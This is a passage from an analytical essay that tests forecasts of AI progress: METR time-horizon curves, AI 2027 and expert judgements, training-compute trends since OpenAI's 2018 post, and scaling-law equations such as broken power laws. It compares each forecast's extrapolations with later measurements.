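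Changing the task suite can also exaggerate growth. Costa found that a doubling on METR's first suite corresponded to about 2.3-fold growth on the second. If that conversion held for the whole rise from 1 to 27 hours, the horizon would have grown about 16-fold on the original scale, doubling every five months. At the upper end of Costa's interval, the doubling time would be 5.8 months, just inside METR's original confidence interval. The exponential was probably too slow, but it is uncertain by how much.

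METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. As of September 2026, it had added no models since 8 May, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as lacking published time horizons. The 27-hour model may also have come out before November, in which case growth up to its release was faster than calculated.

### An S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025

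Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. They estimated the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. They report that METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

The data had changed since METR's attempt, but the scale of the fit probably mattered too. Because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes rather than in log minutes, the newest models almost completely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues observe that progress since o1-preview, in September 2024, looks like a straight line when plotted in minutes. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so the best-fitting one has its midpoint among these models.

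A rough reconstruction shows how badly such a curve can fit the older models. The fitted curve reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, between the releases of o3 and Grok 4. METR then estimated their time horizons at 92 and 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 3.4 hours that also passes through one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 11 seconds instead of 4 minutes. That is about 20 times too low, but it adds only about 1 to the average squared error.

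Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their average squared error. The last column shows the square root of that average, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit used | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Time horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 min |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | Success on each task | 204 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of time horizons | 340 | 18 min |
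| Base and reasoning, both splines | Success on each task | 512 | 23 min |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Success on each task | 2,875 | 54 min |

The three two-part models are the fairest to compare, because Ge and colleagues fitted all of them to the same task results. The S-shaped version had a much lower error than the exponential one, but that error is in-sample and measured in minutes.

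New results contradicted the single S-curve almost immediately. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. The model's estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was already above the curve's approximate ceiling, though the estimate's interval included the ceiling. The interval for Opus 4.6 was entirely above the ceiling, starting at 5.3 hours.

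The predicted inflection date was also wrong. Gains measured in hours should shrink after an inflection point, but the best measured time horizon rose by two and a half hours between August and November 2025, and by about seven hours in the next three months.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame of S-curves that people predicted too early. The criticism of the curve is fair, but the ranking is a little harsh because Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. They also called continued exponential growth plausible and acknowledged that they had tested every curve in-sample and that their two-part models had more constants than METR's line. They asked others to check which forecasts did better as new data arrived.

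### The two-part model

The S-shaped two-part model was their more serious proposal. It multiplies a base S-curve by a reasoning factor that follows a second S-curve. The inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off.

Reasoning has half its final strength at its inflection point, so its later growth can at most double the time horizon. Base capability should add little after that, because its own inflection point came a year and a half earlier. METR's exponential gives a time horizon of four to five hours for June 2026, so the model's ceiling should be around nine hours.

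Both forecasts were already too low by the date when they were expected to diverge, although METR made no new measurements for its chart around then. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 had passed nine hours in February. For November, the exponential gave about 7 hours and the two-part model probably gave something similar, but the measured value was 27 hours. Both were therefore too low by a factor of roughly three to five, an error much larger than the difference between the two forecasts. The results don't settle whether progress will level off once reasoning matures, since a two-part model with faster growth and a higher ceiling could still fit.

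Ge and colleagues list two further weaknesses. Nobody has tested their assumption that base capability and reasoning multiply each other, and their model combines many separate improvements, such as better data and new training algorithms, into two components. If a third component started to grow in 2026, it would look like a failure of the two-part model. This makes the general model hard to refute, though the published version has clearly forecast badly.

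### Curves that speed up

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has forecast growth faster than any exponential. A simple form of such growth makes each doubling take a fixed fraction q less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the time horizon after t months is

h(t) = h₀·(1 − qt/D)^(−k), where k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − q)

The curve reaches infinity after D/q months. With q = 1/2, k is 1 and the curve is an ordinary hyperbola. With q = 0.1, k is 6.6 and the curve stays close to an exponential for much longer.

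An infinite value is less absurd for time horizons than for world population. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI general enough to succeed at tasks of any length would technically have an infinite time horizon. The date when a curve reaches infinity still depends on details that the data can't determine. The three curves in the table all rise from 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026.

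| Each doubling takes | First doubling | Doubling time in November 2026 | Time horizon in November 2027 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 4.2 months | 4.2 months | about 200 hours | Never |
| 5% less time | 4.6 months | 3.6 months | about 310 hours | Late 2032 |
| 10% less time | 5.1 months | 3.1 months | about 700 hours | Mid-2029 |

Between March 2025 and November 2026, the three curves always differ by less than a quarter, which is smaller than the usual scatter of individual models around METR's trend. The middle curve matches METR's latest doubling time, but the change of task suite could explain that doubling time equally well. Another possible explanation is that growth sped up once in 2024 and then continued as a steady exponential. A measurement in late 2027 would separate the first and last curves more clearly, if METR has tasks long enough to make it.

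*AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential forecast was too fast in its first year. A commenter on tdo's post read it as predicting a time horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes on that measure. Even Opus 4.5 reached only about an hour if METR's usual ratio between the 50% and 80% figures held, which would make the forecast at least four times too high.

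The *AI 2027* forecast was probably still too high in autumn 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data at 80% success with the *AI 2027* scenario and with an estimate of METR's time horizons based on the ECI. The scenario's values are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. The METR-based values are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, so *AI 2027* was about three times as high as the METR-based estimate.

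The project's later model made the opposite error on a different quantity, underestimating how much AI was speeding up AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this speedup had reached a factor of 1.7 at Anthropic in November 2026. Even the most aggressive version of the model, from less than three months earlier, had given that much acceleration a probability below 4%. The update estimates that actual progress on this measure was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

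The figure of 1.7 relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders can't check whether the forecasting model failed or the estimate is too high.

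Lifland and colleagues then used several extrapolations to date a superhuman AI researcher. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would sooner rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. The predicted date depends heavily on what they extrapolate:

- A straight line through the recent growth of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
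- An exponential through staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 makes the date later.

None of these dates has arrived, so they aren't yet evidence for or against faster-than-exponential curves. The last result also shows how sensitive the full model is to one more data point.

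### How long a trend should last

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes that people who don't know what drives a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has. The essay illustrates the reasoning with geysers. If a sign says a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have to arrive just before the end of the wait. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

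For a trend that has lasted T years, the rule gives a probability of x/(T + x) that it will change within the next x years. METR's exponential trend had lasted six years by March 2025, so the rule gave a 22% chance of a change by November 2026. The growth rate did change, rising by more than half. An event with a probability of 22% is not very surprising, so this one outcome is only weak evidence about whether the rule works.

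Whether the trend continued depends on how it is defined. Time horizons stopped doubling every seven months in 2024 or 2025, but their growth was still exponential in November 2026. The essay mainly argues against people who expect growth to flatten soon, so the relevant test is whether growth stayed exponential.

A forecaster choosing a growth rate has to date the trend from its latest change. In November 2026, a trend dating from April 2024 would have had a 28% chance of changing within a year, compared with 11% for one dating from 2019. The rule doesn't indicate whether the next change will be a speed-up or a slowdown, so it can justify wider error bars around an exponential but gives no reason to prefer a curve that bends either way.

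The essay argues that people who predict AI will stop short of some capability should either explain the process behind their forecast or say why they reject the rule. The same demand applies to people who predict continuous acceleration, because a speed-up also departs from the existing trend.

### Forecasts by judgement

Ajeya Cotra published a time-horizon forecast on 14 January 2026 and reviewed it seven weeks later. In January, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster than that trend. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

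Then METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents had built programs, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

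METR's November estimate of 27 hours was close to Cotra's January median and far below the March guess. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, still inside Cotra's January range. The March revision may still have been right, because Cotra was predicting performance on tasks like those in the earlier suite, and the new tasks may be harder. But the revision relied partly on a measurement with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Such a noisy estimate is a better reason to widen the range substantially than to raise the central forecast fourfold.

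Cotra's first reaction matches a wider pattern. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

One of the larger misses was Todd's own forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, an error of 3.5 logits.

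These judgements covered many quantities over the same 18 months, so a single acceleration in AI progress could have made most of them too low. They are good evidence that forecasters were slow to adjust to faster progress in this period, but weaker evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI. The gap between Cotra's March guess and METR's November figure is also a reason not to simply add a correction to every forecast.

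### Shorter tasks inside companies

Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of research tasks AI can complete in real work. The data come from OpenAI and Google, which have begun to publish how their models perform on internal work. For the same models at 80% success, Naam finds that METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable model available on 1 September 2026, the METR-based estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

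That 26.7 hours was converted from the ECI rather than measured, and its closeness to METR's 27 hours, which is for 50% success, is probably a coincidence. If the ECI estimate is for 80% success, as the comparison suggests, METR's usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons would reduce the measured 27 hours to about five or six. That is still roughly 20 to 35 times OpenAI's figure, but the conversion from the ECI would account for much of the factor of 133.

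Naam discusses three replies from critics: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks may be impossible. A lead by Anthropic could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which is between different companies' models, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which don't involve comparisons across companies.

Impossible tasks could greatly affect a comparison of 80% time horizons, but would affect a comparison at 50% much less. Suppose a model's 80% time horizon is a fifth of its 50% time horizon when every task is possible, but 15% of real tasks are impossible whatever their length, perhaps because a necessary file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all real tasks, the model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On METR's logistic curve, this cuts the 80% time horizon to a fifth of its previous value, while the 50% time horizon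 falls by only a third.

Task lengths also depend on who is timed. METR's mostly come from skilled contractors new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues in METR's own code. Company researchers know their own work, so a task they would finish in half an hour might take one of METR's contractors several hours. If this factor applied in full, it would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

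Real work is also messier than automatically scored tests. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses support Naam's point that a time horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks doesn't mean that AI can do any 27-hour job.

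Most of this objection therefore concerns how time horizons are measured rather than the shape of their growth curve. If time horizons on company work were always 33 times shorter, they would follow the same exponential five doublings later, a delay of about a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on METR's tidier and messier tasks, although models did worse on the messier ones. METR also found exponential growth in other domains, but with time horizons of very different lengths. However, Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured may not extend to work whose results are hard to check.

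Naam's one claim about the curve is that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI's results for longer tasks suggest faster growth. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. If success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's tests, that improvement is equivalent to a time horizon that doubles about every four months. However, the mix of tasks that staff gave the agents may have changed over that period, which could have raised or lowered the apparent rate.

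## Forecasts of training compute against what was built

Forecasts of training compute can be tested over a longer period than forecasts of time horizons, which are less than two years old. *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, OpenAI, 2018) described the compute used in the largest training runs as growing exponentially, doubling every 3.4 months.

### The 3.4-month trend

The main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers a 300,000-fold increase in training compute. AlexNet was an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero was a program from October 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The chart includes only well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much.

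Amodei and Hernandez, where possible, counted the arithmetic operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they estimated the total from the hardware's speed and the training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each rated at 1.58 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chips ran at a third of that speed, training took about 5 × 10^17 operations. Counting operations directly gave a figure within 10% of this. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10^23 operations.

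"AI and Compute" aimed for estimates of training compute that were correct within a factor of two or three. If its figure for AlphaGo Zero were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would be 3.1 or 3.7 months instead of 3.4. Even smaller changes matter over a long forecast. The first version of the post, which AI Impacts quotes, gave 3.5 months, and the correction to 3.4 nearly doubles a nine-year projection.

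OpenAI said the trend might continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. It also said that past trends alone could not show how long the trend would last. It did not forecast compute as far ahead as 2026.

### Nine years later

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, it would have doubled about 32 times by October 2026. That is growth by a factor of about 3.6 billion, to a training run of 5 × 10^32 operations. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27 operations, so the extrapolation is too high by a factor of about 550,000, or 5.7 orders of magnitude. The extrapolated curve reaches GPT-6 Astra's level in May 2021, more than five years early.

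The table compares the trend with four large training runs. The figure for Grok 4, the largest known run as of September 2026, comes from Epoch AI, and the others come from Bhatia.

| Date | Model | Estimated operations | 3.4-month trend | Trend too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^27 | 2,800 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^28 | 4,000 |
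| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^31 | 50,000 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | almost 10^27 | 5 × 10^32 | 550,000 |

Most of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, had built up by early 2022. GPT-3.5 used only about 17 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a doubling every 13 months. Growth then sped up again, to a doubling every 6.4 months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Starting from AlphaGo Zero made the forecast worse, because that system was exceptionally large for its time. OpenAI's own GPT-1, released the following year, used less than one eight-thousandth as much compute. Starting from the latest value improved forecasts of technology costs, but in a series of records the latest value may be an outlier. Even so, if AlphaGo Zero was ten times larger than normal for 2017, the starting point explains only one of the 5.7 orders of magnitude of error, and the growth rate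 explains the rest.

### Spending has a budget

The compute in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Their growth factors therefore multiply too:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar

Training compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows by a factor of 11.5 a year. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year, so spending must grow by a factor of about 8.2. OpenAI attributed the trend mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and it expected cost to limit the trend eventually.

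OpenAI also gave the figures needed to estimate when spending would reach its limit. The hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that absolute limits were far away. But if the cost for one run started at $5 million and multiplied by 8.2 each year, it would grow 200,000-fold, to $1 trillion, in less than six years. It would be $330 million in 2020, $22 billion in 2022 and $1.5 trillion in 2024. By late 2026 it would be more than $200 trillion, well above the world's yearly economic output.

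Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long experiments could keep growing at this pace. Reasoning from a budget gave better guidance than the fitted line because it showed that the trend had to break by about 2024. Growth had already fallen far behind the trend by 2022, although the largest technology companies could have afforded $22 billion. A budget limit gives only the latest possible date for a slowdown, since companies may stop increasing their spending long before they reach it.

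### Slower estimates

A larger dataset, covering 2012 to 2022, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. Either including the later years or treating unusually large models as a separate trend is enough to explain the difference from OpenAI's figure.

In an addendum, OpenAI extended its data back to 1959 and found an older, much slower trend, in which training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. These older estimates are accurate only to about a factor of ten. The table extends each of the three trends from a large model near the end of its data.

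| Period of data | Doubling time | Starting model | Projection for October 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2012 | 2 years | AlexNet | 7 × 10^19 | 15 million times too low |
| 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | AlphaGo Zero | 5 × 10^32 | 550,000 times too high |
| 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | GPT-3.5 | 2 × 10^27 | 2 times too high |

A trend that had held for half a century broke as soon as researchers became willing to spend much more. The faster trend that replaced it lasted about five years. The 5.7-month trend was far more accurate, though its forecast horizon was the shortest, at four and a half years. Its small error is partly luck, because starting the projection a year later, from GPT-4, would have made it about four times too high.

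*Trends in AI*, which Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is a doubling time of 5.2 months, with a range of 4.6 to 6.0 months. No later data exist to test this estimate. As a rough check, fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would have given 3.7 × 10^27 operations by October 2026, nearly four times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Like AlphaGo Zero, Grok 4 set a record when it came out, so the gap may be due as much to an unusually high starting point as to slower growth.

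### The slower exponential in hardware

Computation per dollar has a much steadier record. Over the 37 years of Farmer and Lafond's transistor series, the number of transistors a dollar could buy doubled about every 17 months. Training compute provides indirect evidence of the same trend. For most of the period from 1959 to 2012 it roughly tracked Moore's law, which suggests that budgets changed little and that growth came mainly from cheaper computation.

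AI chips have improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on them has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. A 2023 forecast of a doubling every two years would have been only about 15% too low after three years.

Over shorter periods, performance per dollar improves in steps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. Three years is too short to show that the rate will last, and OpenAI expected physics to eventually limit chip efficiency.

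The main uncertainty in forecasting training compute is how fast spending will grow. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying this by 1.49, the annual gain in hardware performance per dollar, gives 5.2, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that compute grows fivefold a year. Four more years at these rates would multiply hardware performance per dollar by about 5 and spending by 150, raising compute more than 700-fold by late 2030. If spending stopped growing now, compute would rise about 5-fold over the same period.

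The spending figure is less certain than the hardware one. In 2025, when the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimated that spending was growing 2.4 times a year. Starting from $300 million, the cost of training a single model would reach $1 trillion in six and a half years if it grew 3.5 times a year, but would take more than nine years at 2.4 times a year.

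### The next limits

Limits on the length of training runs, as well as money, may slow the present trend. Runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. It expects frontier runs to reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and its doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips at once, so this forecast is also conditional.

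Chip production may be harder to get around. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the share of each year's new computing power that a training run needs doubles annually. At that rate, the share would rise from 1% to 100% in less than seven years.

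The leading companies have so far taken a growing share of the world's chip supply, so their compute has grown faster than the supply itself. Epoch AI thought their combined share was probably still under half, but expected it to rise a lot within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the industry can make.

For the next year or two, construction plans are a better guide to training compute than any fitted curve, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest known site, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. It expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing power of the largest single site would therefore grow about 2.2 times a year, while training compute has been growing fivefold. Training compute could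 still keep up that rate over the period if developers trained across several sites or gave a larger share of each site to one model.

### A series that is partly guessed

All the later comparisons depend on estimates of how much training compute companies used, and most companies no longer publish the figures. Epoch AI marks its estimates for several Claude models as speculative. It lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 operations but, based partly on comparison with other companies' models, considers anything from 0.5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 likely. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet relies on comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and the top of the range is about nine times the bottom.

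In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That count includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

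Vladimir_Nesov, an outside estimator, guessed in a reply to backslashN that recent Opus models took 3 × 10^26 operations of pre-training, then cut the estimate to about a quarter within hours. The new guess halves the amount of hardware and assumes 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the operations that older chips can perform. The revision also shows a weakness in measuring training by operations, because two runs that use the same chips for the same time can differ twofold depending on the arithmetic.

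Overestimates distort a trend little if every figure is too high by the same factor. They matter more when early figures are accurate, because developers published them, and recent ones are too high. Suppose compute grew fourfold a year for six years, but the last estimate is four times too high. A line from the first point to the last then shows fivefold growth a year. Extending that line for four more years gives a forecast ten times too high. Starting from the inflated last estimate accounts for a factor of four, and the inflated growth rate accounts for the remaining factor of 2.5.

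Anthropic's disclosure doesn't prove that this has happened to Epoch AI's trend. Opus 4 came out in 2025, so a statement about 2026 models doesn't contradict the estimate for Opus 4, and the trend also includes other companies' models. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the competitors' figures may need less correction. Still, errors of two to four times are as large as the differences between recent forecasts and the estimated size of GPT-6 Astra. The 2018 trend was too far off for any plausible correction to fix, but nobody can yet say whether 5.2 or 6.4 months better describes recent growth.

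### What compute trends still predict

Compute trends help estimate how many models will cross a regulatory threshold. The first model above 10^26 operations was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by early 2027. Kaplan's statement makes that number less likely, since many of the candidates would be Claude models. It also makes the projection harder to check. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations.

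The size of a single training run is a weaker guide to what a model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says developers use large amounts of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to very large runs. It adds that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for Claude's results at modest scale.

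A lack of money is unlikely to have kept those Claude models small. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for experiments, other training and serving customers, so total spending can grow quickly even if individual training runs don't.

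Total research compute may therefore predict progress better than the largest run does. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress depends on research labour, human or AI, and on compute for experiments:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling compute alone raises the rate of progress by 37%. Tadepalli argues that as AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments. Allowing for this lowers the share of Anthropic's recent acceleration attributed to AI from METR's 80% to less than half. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation. Testing it would require a history of how much compute each company has used for research, which is harder to estimate from outside than the size of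 a training run.

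## Scaling experiments: power laws and bent curves tested at larger scale

Company histories mix changes in compute with changes in data and training methods. In a scaling experiment, developers keep the method fixed, train a series of small models with different amounts of compute, and fit a curve to the results. They use the curve to predict a much larger model's performance, then train that model to test the prediction out of sample. The forecast horizon is measured as a multiple of compute instead of in years. At the recent pace of fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs doubles in about five months and grows 18-fold in about 22 months.

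### A power law with a floor

Most scaling experiments measure pre-training loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss for that word. The model's overall loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens. It would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, and 1.39 if it gave each 25%.

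The standard equation is a power law in compute, C, with a constant added:

y(C) = y_∞ + a·C^(−b)

The constant y_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trace the form to a 1994 paper by Cortes and others, which used the number of training examples as the input. They credit Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and others with making it well known in 2020 and extending it to compute.

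In this invented example, the floor is 2, a = 1, b = 0.15, and compute is in multiples of the smallest run. The last column shows a power law without a floor, fitted only to the first four runs.

| Compute | Loss | Power law without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| 1,000 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 2.15 |
| 100,000 | 2.18 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 1.83 |

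Every tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the loss above the floor, so the gains shrink from 0.29 for the first tenfold increase to 0.05 for the last. The curve without a floor comes within about 1% of all four small runs, but with a thousand times more compute its prediction is 14% too low and falls below the floor, where no model could reach. Wright's law predicts costs well without including a floor, but costs can keep halving for decades, unlike loss.

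### Choosing a curve by its extrapolation error

For years, researchers mostly judged scaling laws by how well they fitted existing data. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* that this can mislead. They trained an image-recognition network on up to 500 million examples and measured its error rate on ImageNet, a standard image test, after showing it ten labelled pictures of each kind of object. Power laws with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 nearly overlapped in that range, because a change in the exponent could offset a change in the floor, the error that remains however much data is added. The exponent −0.24 fitted best, but −0.40 best predicted the error at one to two billion examples. A steeper curve needs a higher floor to pass through the same points, so the best-fitting curve had too low a floor and predicted too much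 improvement.

The start of the curve causes trouble too. Very small models do no better than random guessing, so their results barely change with scale until learning takes hold. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed an equation that allows for this:

(y − y_∞) / (y₀ − y)^α = a·x^(−b)

In this formula, x is the quantity being scaled, y₀ is the error rate from random guessing and α is a constant estimated from the data. The formula is the power law with a floor when α = 0, and exactly a logistic curve in the logarithm of x when α = 1. An S-curve in log compute therefore approaches its limit as a power law of compute, and the two forms differ mainly before they near that limit.

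Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested four equations on 92 tasks, 72 in image classification and 20 in translation and other language work. For each task, they fitted the equations to results from the lower half of the range of scales and predicted the upper half. Their equation extrapolated better than the older ones in several domains. But this kind of test extrapolates to only twice the largest scale used in the fit, which is about five months of growth at the frontier.

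Caballero and colleagues went further and let the power law change slope. They borrowed the idea from astrophysics, where smoothly "broken" power laws are common. With one break, the equation is

y = y_∞ + a·x^(−b)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c·f)

The break comes at x = d. The part of y above the floor scales roughly as x^(−b) well before the break and as x^(−(b + c)) well after it, and f sets how gradual the change is. With no breaks, the equation is again the power law with a floor. Unlike the simpler forms, it can fit results that get worse with scale before they improve.

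They used the tasks that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released. The table gives the share of tasks on which each equation extrapolated best. The shifted power law adds a constant to the scale before raising the sum to a power.

| Equation | Image tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, no floor | 3% | 10% |
| Power law with a floor | 4% | 5% |
| Shifted power law | 10% | 10% |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' equation | 14% | 0% |
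| Broken power law | 69% | 75% |

This result goes against the tests on costs and telephones, where extra constants made forecasts worse. A broken power law with one break has six constants, twice as many as a power law with a floor. Two differences probably explain its success. A controlled experiment has much less noise than a price history, so there is less for a flexible curve to overfit. The forecasts were also short, and at twice the fitted scale a curve mostly needs the right slope at the end of the data. (Caballero and colleagues do report accurate extrapolation over more than a factor of ten in some further tests.)

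A count of wins also doesn't show how large the margins were. For one network's error rate on a bird-recognition test, the power law with a floor missed by about 9%, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' equation by 3% and the broken power law by 2%. For another network on the same test, the misses were about 7%, 1.5% and 1.7%. The 72 image tasks use only six networks and four sets of pictures, so they are far from independent. They are good evidence against the plain power law for task errors, but weaker evidence that the broken power law predicts better than other bent curves.

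No equation can predict a sharp break from data that stop before it. Suppose c = 0.3 and the largest experiment reaches half the scale at which the break occurs. At that scale, a gradual break (f = 1) already lowers the part of y above the floor by 11%, while a sharp one (f = 0.1) lowers it by only 0.003%, which no experiment could detect. The same problem arises in forecasting epidemics whose early and late growth have different causes.

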